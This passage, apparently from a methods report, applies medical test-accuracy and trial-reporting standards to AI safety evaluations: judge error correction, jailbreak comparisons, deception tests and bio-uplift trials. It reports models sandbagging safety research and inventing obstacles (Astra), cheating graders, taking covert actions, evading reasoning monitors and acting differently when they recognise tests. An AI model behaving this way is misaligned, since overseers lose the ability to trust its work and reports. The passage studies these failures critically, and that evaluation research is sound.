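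GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 each rated their own conversations highest, which suggests favouritism, but the same table could result if each model had learned its developer's idea of good behaviour. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, tried to separate favouritism from general leniency. Afrasyab deleted the second half of a user's last message in medical conversations and checked whether four models acknowledged that information was missing. Judges from the same four developers scored every reply. After adjusting for each judge's general leniency, judges still gave higher scores to replies from their own developer's model (p = 0.04). Four judges and four models can be paired in only 24 ways, so the design could not produce a lower p-value, and a firmer answer would need more developers. The effect was large enough to change which model looked safest.

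Afrasyab and two independent clinicians also labelled 50 replies as a blinded reference standard, without seeing the model's name or any judge's verdict. The four judges approved 66% to 84% of the replies, while the stricter clinician approved 52% and the other approved 70%. All four judges were therefore more lenient than the stricter clinician, but not all were more lenient than the other. The judges in Maple and colleagues' study instead tended to flag safe replies as unsafe, so an evaluator can't assume which way a new judge will err.

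### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

If evaluators know a judge's sensitivity and specificity, they can estimate the true rate of harmful replies with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect medical tests:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful replies and correctly passes 95% of harmless ones. The table shows what it would report on average.

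| True rate of harmful replies | Rate the judge reports | Share of flagged replies that are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 95% |
| 10% | 13.5% | 67% |
| 2% | 6.7% | 27% |
| 1% | 5.85% | 15% |
| 0% | 5% | 0% |

When harm is rare, most of the responses this judge flags as harmful are false alarms. If a developer halved the true rate from 2% to 1%, the reported rate would fall by only an eighth. Above a true rate of one in three, the judge would understate the rate of harm because it would miss more harmful responses than it falsely flagged.

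A false-alarm rate of 5% is realistic. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared several published judges with human labels, and the best of them wrongly flagged 5.8% of harmless replies on one dataset. The study also warns against relying on accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, when there are unequal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. If 1% of replies are harmful, a judge that labels every reply harmless is 99% accurate.

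MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* reports much higher error rates for its judge, which passed 17.1% of violating replies and flagged 29.7% of harmless ones. The same judge scored the ordinary safety test. The top grade on that test, "Excellent", requires violations in no more than 0.1% of replies, and the paper reports that no model earned it. If the judge wrongly flagged anywhere near 29.7% of harmless replies there, even a model that never produced a violation could not earn the grade.

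*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adds a confidence interval to the Rogan–Gladen formula. The interval accounts for chance variation in both the test and the human-labelled calibration set used to measure the judge's error rates. The calibration set often contributes more of this variation. Suppose the judge in the table flags 134 of 2,000 replies (6.7%), and the evaluators measured its error rates on 100 harmful and 100 harmless replies. An ordinary 95% interval around the raw figure runs from about 5.7% to 7.9% and excludes the true rate of 2%. The corrected interval runs from 0% to about 6%, which includes the true rate but is too wide to be much use.

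Evaluators should label more harmless replies, because at low rates of harm nearly all the uncertainty comes from the judge's specificity. Lee and colleagues derive an allocation rule that gives about ten harmless replies for every harmful one in this example. With 2,000 harmless replies in the calibration set, the interval would narrow to between 0.3% and 3.8%.

Evaluators could also skip the judge and have people label a random sample of replies. If they labelled 200 and found four harmful ones, the interval would run from about 0.5% to 5%, which is narrower than the one from the judge and its 200 calibration labels. Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when a judge is worth using, given a fixed number of human labels. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal and the true rate is 2%, both must be above about 98%. None of the seven judges they tested on people's preferences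 between chatbot answers met the condition for that task, although one judge did on another benchmark. A judge is still useful for finding harmful replies. If 1% of 10,000 replies are harmful, the judge in the table flags 585, and a person who reads those will find about 90 of the 100 harmful ones.

The correction assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the calibration replies and the test replies. The proportion of harmful replies can differ between the two sets, so evaluators can add harmful replies to the calibration set, as they usually must. But a new jailbreak may produce a kind of reply that the judge often misclassifies. Maple and colleagues added two jailbreaks after they had fixed their labelled set, so the set doesn't directly measure the judge's errors on those. If the reported rate is below the judge's assumed false-alarm rate, the formula gives a negative number.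 If chance can't explain that, the error rates don't carry over to the test replies.

### When two rates can be compared

Readers often use attack success rates to decide which of two models is safer, or which of two jailbreaks is stronger. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many such comparisons fail, either because the two rates measure different things or because at least one is measured badly.

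In one published comparison, a new jailbreak method succeeded on 89% of requests and an established method on 31%. The new method was given 392 tries at each request and counted as successful if its best reply was harmful, while the old method had only one reply scored. If a request draws a harmful reply just 1% of the time, 392 tries will produce at least one with 98% probability. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to judging one drug by two-year survival and its rival by three-year survival. They also sent ordinary harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to an older model 50 times each at a setting that makes replies more varied, and got at least one harmful reply to 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaks had reached 88% on the same model with about as many tries, though with a different judge.

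Using the same judge for two models doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. In another of their examples, two models both give harmful replies half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the first appears to do so 46% of the time and the second 60%. This happens if the judge has a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 84% on the first model's replies, but 90% and 70% on the second's. The judge then misses more of the first model's harmful replies and wrongly flags more of the second's harmless ones.

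*AILuminate* grades each model by dividing its violation rate by that of a reference system, and its developers argue that this largely cancels the judge's bias because the bias affects both. The cancellation is only partial, because false alarms push the ratio towards 1 and make weaker models look closer to the reference than they are. If the true rates are 2% for the model and 1% for the reference, the judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would report 6.7% and 5.85%. The true ratio of 2 earns a "Fair", but the reported ratio of about 1.15 earns a "Good".

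QUADAS-C, the clinical tool for comparing two tests, has a useful list of conditions. Yang, Mallett and colleagues (*Quadas-c*, 2021) developed it with 24 international experts. It applies fairly directly to comparing two jailbreaks, since both can be used on the same requests. Comparing two models requires more adaptation, and the second column of this table is an extrapolation.

| What QUADAS-C looks for | Equivalent for two models |
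|---|---|
| Every participant gets both tests, or researchers assign the tests at random | Both models get the same requests, with the same number of tries and the same rule for counting a success |
| Readers of one test do not know the result of the other | The judge sees neither the model's name nor the other model's reply |
| Both tests face the same reference standard | People label replies from both models by the same rules, with enough labels to measure the judge's errors on each model separately |
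| Data go missing at similar rates | Evaluators count blocked, empty and unreadable replies in the same way for both |

Evaluators probably neglect the third condition most often, because it doubles the labelling. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends that evaluators justify using one calibration set for several models and report how much the judge's quality differs across those models. It also finds that when two models are nearly tied, a small remaining bias can put the wrong one ahead.

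### When the test finds no failures

A developer may report that a model gave no harmful replies. If n independent trials produce no failures, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is roughly 3 ÷ n (the rule of three). After 100 trials without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

If the true rate is 1%, the chance of n clean trials in a row is 0.99^n, which first drops below 5% at n = 299. Evaluators therefore need 299 clean trials to exclude a rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, about 3,000 to exclude one in 1,000, and about 300,000 to exclude one in 100,000.

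Kaur, who works at a security company, applies this reasoning to AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful prompts. If a model passes all 520, that is good evidence against a 1% failure rate, but a model that fails one time in 1,000 would also pass them all 59% of the time. Kaur calculates that for any failure rate below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean trials would not halve the odds that a model has that rate rather than half of it. At such low rates, evaluators would need other evidence, such as attacks by skilled testers who adapt to the model's replies. For a capability that could cause mass casualties, a failure rate of one in 100,000 may still be too high, since a popular model could receive 100,000 harmful requests in a short time.

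These calculations assume independent trials. If evaluators write 30 requests and word each one ten ways, a model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse the others. With a correlation of 0.5 between versions of the same request, the resulting 300 prompts provide about as much information as 55 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 1% to about 5%.

The calculations also assume that the judge catches every failure. If it catches only 90% of harmful replies, the evaluators need 332 clean trials instead of 299. A judge that wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies would almost never return 299 clean verdicts in a row, even for a perfectly safe model. A report of zero failures in a test using such a judge suggests that its false-alarm rate was much lower on these replies, or that people checked the flagged replies and dismissed them all. Checking only the flagged replies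 removes false alarms but doesn't find missed failures, so evaluators should disclose whether the check was limited in this way.

### Which requests go into the test

A refusal test can also be treated as an accuracy study of the model's own decisions. The requests are the participants, harmfulness is the target condition, and a refusal is a positive result. Sensitivity is the share of harmful requests the model refuses, and specificity is the share of harmless requests it answers. This mapping is another extrapolation, but it makes a common weakness easy to see. A test with only harmful requests measures only sensitivity, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

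Maple and colleagues may have found a case of this. Three of the five larger models in their test gave fewer violating replies to the jailbreaks than to the plain requests. These models may be robust, or they may refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, even harmless requests. Testing them on harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak would help distinguish these explanations.

Adding harmless requests doesn't solve the problem if they are too easy. Suppose a model refuses 99% of blatantly harmful requests but only 70% of those that hide their purpose. It answers 99% of plainly harmless questions but only 80% of harmless ones that sound alarming, such as which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. A test with only blatantly harmful and plainly harmless requests would give 99% for both sensitivity and specificity. If half the harmful requests hid their purpose and half the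 harmless ones sounded alarming, sensitivity would be 84.5% and specificity 89.5%. Testing only the easy cases is the case-control flaw, which had the largest estimated effect of any design flaw in the medical studies. A developer could reduce it by including difficult requests of both kinds and reporting results for each group separately.

The labels on the requests can also be wrong, so that a model loses marks for answering a reasonable question. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 prompts labelled harmful. Ordinary models had been counted as failing on it 31% to 52% of the time without any jailbreak. One prompt asked for an explanation of how adult websites charge for subscriptions. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten prompts about political activities. Seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable.

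Evaluators may also let the judge help choose the requests. Maple and colleagues wanted requests that can produce harm but that most models handle safely. They tried about 12,000 prompts on 12 models and kept those for which the judge flagged at least two of the 12 replies. They ranked these by how many replies the judge passed and took the top 75 in each category. Two people then chose 24 of the 75, favouring short, clear requests with an obviously harmful aim.

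A judge with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag two or more of 12 harmless replies about 12% of the time, if its errors were independent. In a category of 1,000 prompts, false alarms alone could let through more than 100 prompts that every model had handled safely, and these would rank high because they tend to have only two flags. The human reviewers would have removed requests with no harmful aim, but not harmful requests that the models had in fact refused. Because of this selection, the 11.1% violation rate for plain requests applies to the 264 chosen prompts, not the original 12,000.

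Even a well-chosen test set usually weights each type of harm equally, although some requests are far more common than others. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of requests that a model fails to refuse by how often people make such requests in practice. A low refusal rate for a rare request might then matter less than a slightly imperfect rate for a common one, unless the rare request could lead to much worse harm.

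## Behavioural tests for deception and sabotage

In one widely used test, a model plays a trading bot. An employee gives it a stock tip that company policy forbids the model to use. If the model trades on the tip, its boss asks whether it had inside information, and the evaluators record whether it lies. Similar tests give a model the chance to sabotage its work or underperform on purpose. Nobody asks the model to misbehave in these tests, unlike in harmful-request tests. Evaluators usually report the share of runs in which the model misbehaves.

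In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models, ran 26 tests of this kind. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*, OpenAI's o3 took "covert actions", such as lying, withholding information or breaking rules, 13.0% of the time before training meant to prevent them and 0.4% afterwards. A clinical reviewer would want to know how the evaluators chose the situations, how they decided that an action was covert, and whether o3 could tell it was being tested. The evaluators did not use the clinical tools, so applying them here is an extrapolation.

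### How evaluators choose the scenarios

If each scenario is treated as a participant, evaluators should, under QUADAS, take a consecutive or random sample of the situations a model meets in use, but they seldom do. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that when the company finds a new way for a model to fail, it often builds a fixed set of tasks around that failure and runs later models on them. This is a sensible way to check whether an old problem has returned, but it resembles recruiting patients who already have a diagnosis. OpenAI also does not state how many scenarios it drafted or dropped.

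If evaluators keep only the scenarios in which an old model misbehaved, a new model can seem safer than the old one even when it isn't. Suppose they draft 1,000 scenarios, run the old model once in each, and keep the 100 in which it misbehaves. If the old model had a 10% chance of misbehaving in every scenario, a new model with the same tendencies would misbehave in about 10 of those 100, and the rate would seem to have fallen from 100% to 10%. Real scenarios differ in how likely they are to elicit misbehaviour, so the false improvement would be smaller, but some of it would remain. Evaluators can remove it by running the old model again on the scenarios they kept. Readers can check for it only if the report gives the number of scenarios at each stage, as STARD's flow diagram does for patients.

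Many scenarios are also implausible. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) examined MASK, a benchmark of model honesty. In one prompt, the model is a secret service agent under the White House, and the President asks whether there has been a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions for its own posture and expression, as if it were writing fiction. Smith and colleagues then asked four Google models whether they would expect such prompts in deployment. All except Gemma, the open model in the group, rated most parts of MASK much less plausible than a control set of prompts from real users.

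A yes-or-no question about whether a prompt is realistic can itself make a model suspect that it isn't, so the researchers also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess the job of the person who had sent each prompt. It often guessed an AI safety researcher or AI engineer for the MASK prompts, but seldom for the real prompts. A QUADAS reviewer would rate this difference as a concern about applicability, even if the evaluators had scored the answers carefully.

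Developers have started to build scenarios from real material. OpenAI takes conversations from actual use, removes identifying details and has different models continue from the same point. Another model simulates the responses of any software tools. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic has seeded scenarios with real internal transcripts. Scenarios built from real material come closer to a random sample, but they may miss rare failures.

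OpenAI also uses AI agents that keep altering a scenario until the model misbehaves. These agents have found models using other people's credentials to finish a task and inventing replacement records without telling the user. A search like this can show that a failure is possible but not how often it happens, because the agents base each new attempt on what has nearly worked.

### The missing reference standard for intent

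Evaluators can't check a deception test against an independent measure of what the model intended, the way a laboratory can check a urine dipstick result against a culture. Smith and colleagues define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else in order to bring about some outcome. To measure how well a test detects this, evaluators need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and Smith and colleagues argue that the field doesn't have them.

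A learned response can look like deliberate deception. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may have misled its owner, or it may have learned only that whining opens the door. Researchers have trained a model to give wrong answers to any user called Alice, but it probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything.

Evaluators can also mistake role-play for deception. The trading bot lies to its boss within a story that the evaluators wrote, and the model may take the story as an instruction to play a dishonest character.

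A prompt can also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very hard to get any other answer about its identity. They think the prompt had changed Gemini's belief, which would make the answer false but honest. After a MASK prompt, by contrast, telling the model to stop role-playing almost always restored its usual identity.

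A wrong answer given on purpose may not be deceptive. In an early version of one test, a user asks a multiple-choice biology question, says the right answer will help make a weapon, and tells the model to reply with a single letter. The evaluators would label a wrong letter as deception if the model normally gets the question right. But Google's Gemma 3 often gave a wrong letter and then told the user it was trying to obstruct the plan.

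Evaluators can get some evidence about intent by changing the situation. If a whining dog stops when its owner is plainly sceptical, it may be taking the owner's beliefs into account. Evaluators can similarly change what a model is told about its listener and see whether its lie changes. This works less well with models than with animals. A researcher can assume that a dog wants food and infer its beliefs from its actions, but a model's goals and beliefs are both uncertain, so several explanations may fit the same behaviour.

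The problem also occurs outside artificial scenarios. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, describes how OpenAI researchers using Astra for safety research noticed it abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that did not exist. They wrote matched pairs of coding tasks, with one task in each pair framed as safety research and the other as capabilities work. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme under the safety framing and 16% under the capabilities framing. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap. Telling Astra to be careful widened its gap by half.

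People who accept these figures still disagree about the motive. Marcus Williams sees no evidence of strategy and thinks Astra may find the tasks suspicious but not want to refuse openly. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the paper on deception detectors, replied to a similar defence that an aligned model would just tell the user it didn't want to help. The motive makes little difference to the researchers who lost days of work, and the matched comparison measured that loss without labelling intent. But the motive matters for predicting where the problem will appear next. A model that is uneasy about tasks resembling attacks should work normally on other safety research, whereas a model that wants safety research to fail might not.

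### Models trained to misbehave

Nobody can identify naturally deceptive models with confidence, so researchers sometimes make deceptive models themselves. An evaluation that misses a deliberately planted fault would probably miss similar faults in other models.

In August 2026, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find, many of which rewarded cheating, as Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* recounts. The resulting model, Hacker Opus, cheated at graded tasks in dozens of ways. Yet it refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot or to escape to the open internet. It would do these things if the prompt mentioned grading and a grader was clearly visible. The model would therefore have passed a test made up only of ordinary requests, even though its makers knew it was misaligned.

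Testing a method on one model can reveal a blind spot, but estimating a detection rate would require many models with planted faults and many without. This would be a case-control design, and the models with planted faults would be like severe cases, which are easier to detect. Smith and colleagues note that models trained to lie often make little effort to hide it, so asking "did you just lie to me?" can be extremely effective. A method that works on these models may fail on one that has a reason to hide its lying.

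Suppose a hypothetical detector catches 95% of models that admit lying when asked and 30% of models that hide it. If a validation study tests it on 90 models that admit lying and 10 that hide it, the overall sensitivity will be about 89%. A developer worried about concealment would need the 30% figure, which the study could show only by reporting the two groups separately.

Researchers can train models to hide their lies better, but then they have trouble confirming that the planted fault is still there. Even in models that aren't hiding anything, training on invented documents doesn't reliably plant a belief, especially an implausible one. Some "known positives" may therefore not have the condition, which would make a good detector look worse than it is. Smith and colleagues see some promise in beliefs that affect other behaviour. In one study, a model did not reveal its belief that its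 user was of a particular gender, but the belief still changed how it behaved.

The OpenAI and Apollo study instead planted a goal in the model, which was to sabotage a hypothetical "GPT-5". Further training suppressed the goal, but hostile prompts brought it back. An evaluator who tested the model only with ordinary prompts might have concluded that the training had removed the goal.

### Written reasoning as evidence

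Many models write out their reasoning before they act. If a model plans in its reasoning to mislead someone and then does so, few people would object to labelling the run deceptive. Smith and colleagues considered such labels sound for 2025 models, which struggled to deceive in complicated ways without writing the plan down first.

The labels are much less reliable when the reasoning contains no plan. Suppose a model deceives in 100 of 1,000 runs and states its intention in 60 of those 100. A monitor that looks for stated intentions finds all 60. If the evaluators also took their labels from the reasoning, they would report a sensitivity of 100%, when the true figure is 60%. This is a form of incorporation bias, because the monitor and the reference standard rely on the same text.

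Some experiments have measured how much a model's written reasoning leaves out. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes one from Anthropic in April 2025, in which researchers slipped hints into test questions. They could see when a hint had changed the answer, which gave them an independent check on the model's explanation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. Those figures may understate how faithful the explanations were, because Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava later showed that a hint can shape the written steps without being explicitly mentioned in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures.

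Leaving something out is different from deliberately hiding it, and evidence from early 2026 on deliberate hiding was encouraging. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a study in which researchers told models to follow rules in their reasoning, such as avoiding a certain word. Most of the more than 13 models succeeded less than 10% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded in 0.3% of long passages of reasoning.

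Newer models are harder to monitor. In a review of Google's October 2026 safety report, Mowshowitz (*Gemini 4 Argon*) concludes that when Gemini 4 Argon has a motive, it can often defeat monitors that read its reasoning, although it then performs worse on hard tasks. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was better at defeating such monitors than GPT-6 Astra in some tests.

Training can also unintentionally make a model's reasoning less reliable as evidence. Smith and colleagues warn that a model may learn to obscure its reasoning if its training rewards depend on the content of that reasoning. Suppose that, after such training, the model that deceived in 100 of 1,000 runs still deceived in 100 but stated its intention in only 20 of them, down from 60. An evaluator who used the reasoning as the reference standard would measure a fall in deception from 6% to 2%, although the true rate stayed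 at 10%.

Training can make a model's written reasoning a less sensitive test for deception. A laboratory culture doesn't have this problem, because its result doesn't depend on how a patient has learned to answer questions. Evaluators therefore can't assume that written reasoning works equally well as a test on two models, or on two checkpoints of the same model. Readers comparing their rates of deception need to know whether training rewarded or penalised what either model wrote in its reasoning. To avoid this loss of sensitivity, Google doesn't train directly against its reasoning monitors, according to a passage that Mowshowitz quotes from its safety report.

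Reasoning can also mislead a monitor that has other evidence. In a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, GPT-6.2 Astra read records of what GPT-6 Astra had done and failed to flag 19% of those that contained a violation. When it also received the full reasoning, it missed 51%. Exame notes that OpenAI's system card gives neither the number of records nor an explanation. The false-alarm rates would help explain the result. If false alarms also fell, the reasoning may have made the monitor more lenient in general, and a lower alarm threshold might recover some of the missed violations. The institute also warns that models from the same family may share blind spots. OpenAI had temporarily asked it to use only OpenAI's models on the full reasoning, so it could not test whether another company's model would have done better.

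In other experiments, reading a model's reasoning revealed problems that a monitor missed when it saw only the model's actions, so evaluators shouldn't discard the reasoning. A stated plan to deceive is good evidence of deception, but reasoning that contains no such plan is only weak evidence of honesty. In the matched tasks for Astra, most of the gap remained after OpenAI removed the runs in which the model explicitly refused or said it had decided to withhold help. The gap shrank substantially only when OpenAI removed every run in which the reasoning expressed even brief ethical doubt.

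### Models that recognise the test

QUADAS-2 includes a question about whether the people interpreting a test know the patient's diagnosis. It has no question about whether the patient knows about the test, because a urine sample can't change in response to being tested. An AI model can recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and may then behave as it predicts the evaluators want.

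RoB 2, Cochrane's risk-of-bias tool for randomised trials, comes closer to addressing this concern. Reviewers use it to check whether participants knew which treatment they were getting. Knowing isn't enough for a bad rating, because reviewers also check whether the trial setting led to departures from the planned treatment that could have affected the outcome. The comparison with evaluation awareness is imperfect, since blinded patients still know they are in a trial. A placebo doesn't stop them from behaving differently under observation, but it helps make the effect similar in both groups.

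The o3 study lacked that balance. Training against covert actions made the models refer more explicitly to being in a test. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed those references from the reasoning, and rarer when they added some. The comparison therefore resembles a trial in which the treated patients are more likely to suspect they are being watched. Some of the fall from 13.0% to 0.4% may reflect greater honesty, but we can't tell how much from the two percentages alone.

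Needham and colleagues made an early measurement of this awareness in 2025. They showed nine models 1,000 transcripts, half from tests and half from real use, and asked which were which (The Decoder, *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*). On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents using tools. Human reviewers scored 0.996 on the agent transcripts. All the models classified too many transcripts as tests, and for some of them the question itself suggested a test.

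Later studies look for suspicion that a model raises unprompted. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) summarises one that Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI published on 3 November 2026. They ran six models through a test of whether an agent respects warnings, and compared the results with the same models' behaviour in similar situations from real coding work. Depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. These figures can't be compared with Needham's to show a trend, because Needham's come from asking the models, while these count only unprompted mentions.

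All six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real work, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. What they thought the test was for may explain the gap. Models succeeded in 61.3% of the runs where they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% of those where they took it for a test of resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they treated a genuine warning as a trick. The real cases only roughly matched the test, so part of the gap may have another cause. Still, evaluators can't assume that a model always looks safer when it is aware of being tested. Models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real work, so the test may still be useful for comparing models even though its percentages are wrong.

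Models' awareness of being tested seems to be increasing. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness than GPT-6 Astra, and Mowshowitz points out that the older model was already highly aware, sometimes without mentioning it in writing. Counts based on written reasoning are therefore likely to be too low, and Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe. Mowshowitz found much higher awareness in Argon than before, but conflicting evidence about the effects of that awareness. In one run, Argon reasoned that it must not tamper with a compiler because doing so would make it a famous example of deceptive AI in a research paper. An evaluator would score that run as good behaviour, but the stated reason might not apply when the model doesn't expect to be observed.

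Reviewers who add their own signalling questions to QUADAS could ask whether the model's behaviour stayed the same when evaluators made the test more or less obvious. Evaluators could answer this by running matched scenarios, without having to establish what the model believed. They would need to make the test more obvious in some scenarios and less obvious in others, since Hacker Opus behaved well until it could see the grader.

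## Randomised trials of AI help with dangerous tasks

In an uplift trial, researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without the AI model. The two groups should therefore be about equally able and motivated, so a large difference in performance is probably due to the model.

Such a trial gives more direct evidence about risk than a question set does. In early 2025, o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, points out in a post that it was unclear whether a novice could use that ability in a laboratory. A trial can measure this. Anthropic adds that AI should be compared with the most accessible alternative, the internet. A model that explains a technique well adds little risk if people can find a nearly as good explanation with a search engine.

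The outcome of a trial is only a stand-in for the harm itself, because researchers use harmless tasks or written plans. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters thought human-caused outbreaks would be only about twice as likely if a future laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift.

### The published trials of 2025 and 2026

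The largest laboratory trial comes from Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt five tasks that used harmless materials and resembled steps in making a virus. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a much smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory.

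Other researchers have studied desk work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered biology questions and did computing tasks. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a three-arm trial in which 67 experts graded the work of 527 red teams on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

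Developers have published few trials. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed one for Anthropic and none for six other developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Anthropic had asked small groups to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded their plans. In its 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described another trial, in which biologists with PhD-level training wrote a virology protocol.

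Except in the three-arm trial, the comparison in this table is between AI plus the internet and the internet alone.

| Trial | Participants | Outcome | Effect, with 95% interval if given | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Completing three core laboratory tasks | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without; risk ratio 0.79 (0.24–2.62) | Mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI |
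| Los Alamos pilot | 10 novices | A complex laboratory procedure | Not statistically significant | o1 |
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | 57 novices | Accuracy on eight sets of tasks | 4.16 times as accurate with AI (2.63–6.87) | Several, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 |
| Three-arm trial | 527 red teams | Expert grades | Below the risk threshold overall, slightly above it for radiological threats | Reasoning models |
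| Anthropic, acquisition plans | Groups of 8–10 | Graded plan | Ratios of 2.53 and 1.70; no interval | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 |
| Anthropic, virology protocol | 12 biologists with AI, 6 without | Critical failures, out of 18 | 4.3 with AI, "significantly better" than without; no interval | Claude Mythos Preview |

Novices with AI answered questions about four times as accurately in the desk-based study, but those in the Active Site laboratory were no more likely to finish the core tasks. The two studies used models of roughly the same generation. The interval for the laboratory result is wide, but its upper limit of 2.62 excludes a fourfold gain. Both results can be right, because answering questions and completing weeks of bench work are different outcomes. Anyone who had used the desk result to predict the laboratory one would have badly overestimated the uplift.

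The laboratory trial also found some signs that AI helped. Hong and colleagues found that 69% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, against 55% of the internet group (p = 0.059). For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a person who reaches a late step has usually passed the earlier ones, so the 22 comparisons are far from independent. In an analysis chosen after seeing the data, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

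### Which CONSORT items matter most

*CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) is a 30-item reporting guideline for randomised trials. Several items cover choices that could reverse the conclusion of an uplift trial.

Eligibility criteria determine whom a trial's result applies to. Researchers can infer little about novices from a trial with PhD biologists, or from a trial with novices about a trained microbiologist who wants help with one difficult step.

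Random allocation prevents selection bias only if nobody can predict or influence it. A recruiter who knows that the next place is in the AI group might save it for a keen candidate, and the group would then do better for reasons unrelated to the model. Under CONSORT, researchers should therefore report how they generated the allocation sequence and how they concealed it until they assigned participants.

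Researchers should also name their primary outcome before they see the data. An eight-week trial produces success rates, partial milestones, completion times and numbers of attempts, and some of these could favour AI by chance. Hong and colleagues tested four individual tasks as secondary outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests. If AI had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 19%.

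People who drop out of a trial are seldom a random sample, so losing them can bias the results. Under CONSORT, trial reports should give the number lost from each group, the reasons, and whether the researchers analysed everyone in the group they were assigned to. In the Active Site trial, 25 people dropped out or missed too many sessions. With everyone included, the difference between groups in growing cells had a p-value of 0.059. Among the 128 who attended regularly, the rates were 80% and 63%, with a p-value of 0.025. The second analysis could be misleading if AI changed who kept coming, for example by keeping weaker participants from giving up.

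The CONSORT-AI items on inputs, user skill and error analysis apply too. According to *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, investigators should state which version of the AI they used and whether it changed during the trial. The input might be a scan in a hospital, but in an uplift trial it is whatever the participant types or photographs, so input handling and user skill are almost the same item. This reading extrapolates from the clinical text.

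Medical researchers report some of these items poorly too. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* reviewed 65 clinical trials and found that the median trial met 90% of the CONSORT-AI items, but many left out the algorithm's version, how to access the algorithm, or a reference to the protocol.

### A paper and a model report, item by item

Hong and colleagues state that their study satisfies CONSORT 2025. Anthropic doesn't present its virology trial as a CONSORT report, so applying the same items to it is an extrapolation. "Not stated" in this table means only that the information is missing from Anthropic's account.

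| Item | Active Site trial | Anthropic's virology protocol trial |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Adults with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques | PhD-level biologists without weapons or defence expertise |
| Allocation | By an independent statistician, at random within morning and afternoon sessions | Not stated |
| Concealment | Study staff had no access to the allocation table | Not stated |
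| Sample size | 75 per group, calculated from expected success rates | 6 with the internet, 10 with Claude Opus 4.6, 12 with Mythos Preview; no reason given |
| Outcome set in advance | Registered before the trial, with one success threshold lowered before unblinding | Scoring rule and threshold given, but no date or registration |
| Blinding | Assessors and analysts did not know the groups | Not stated |
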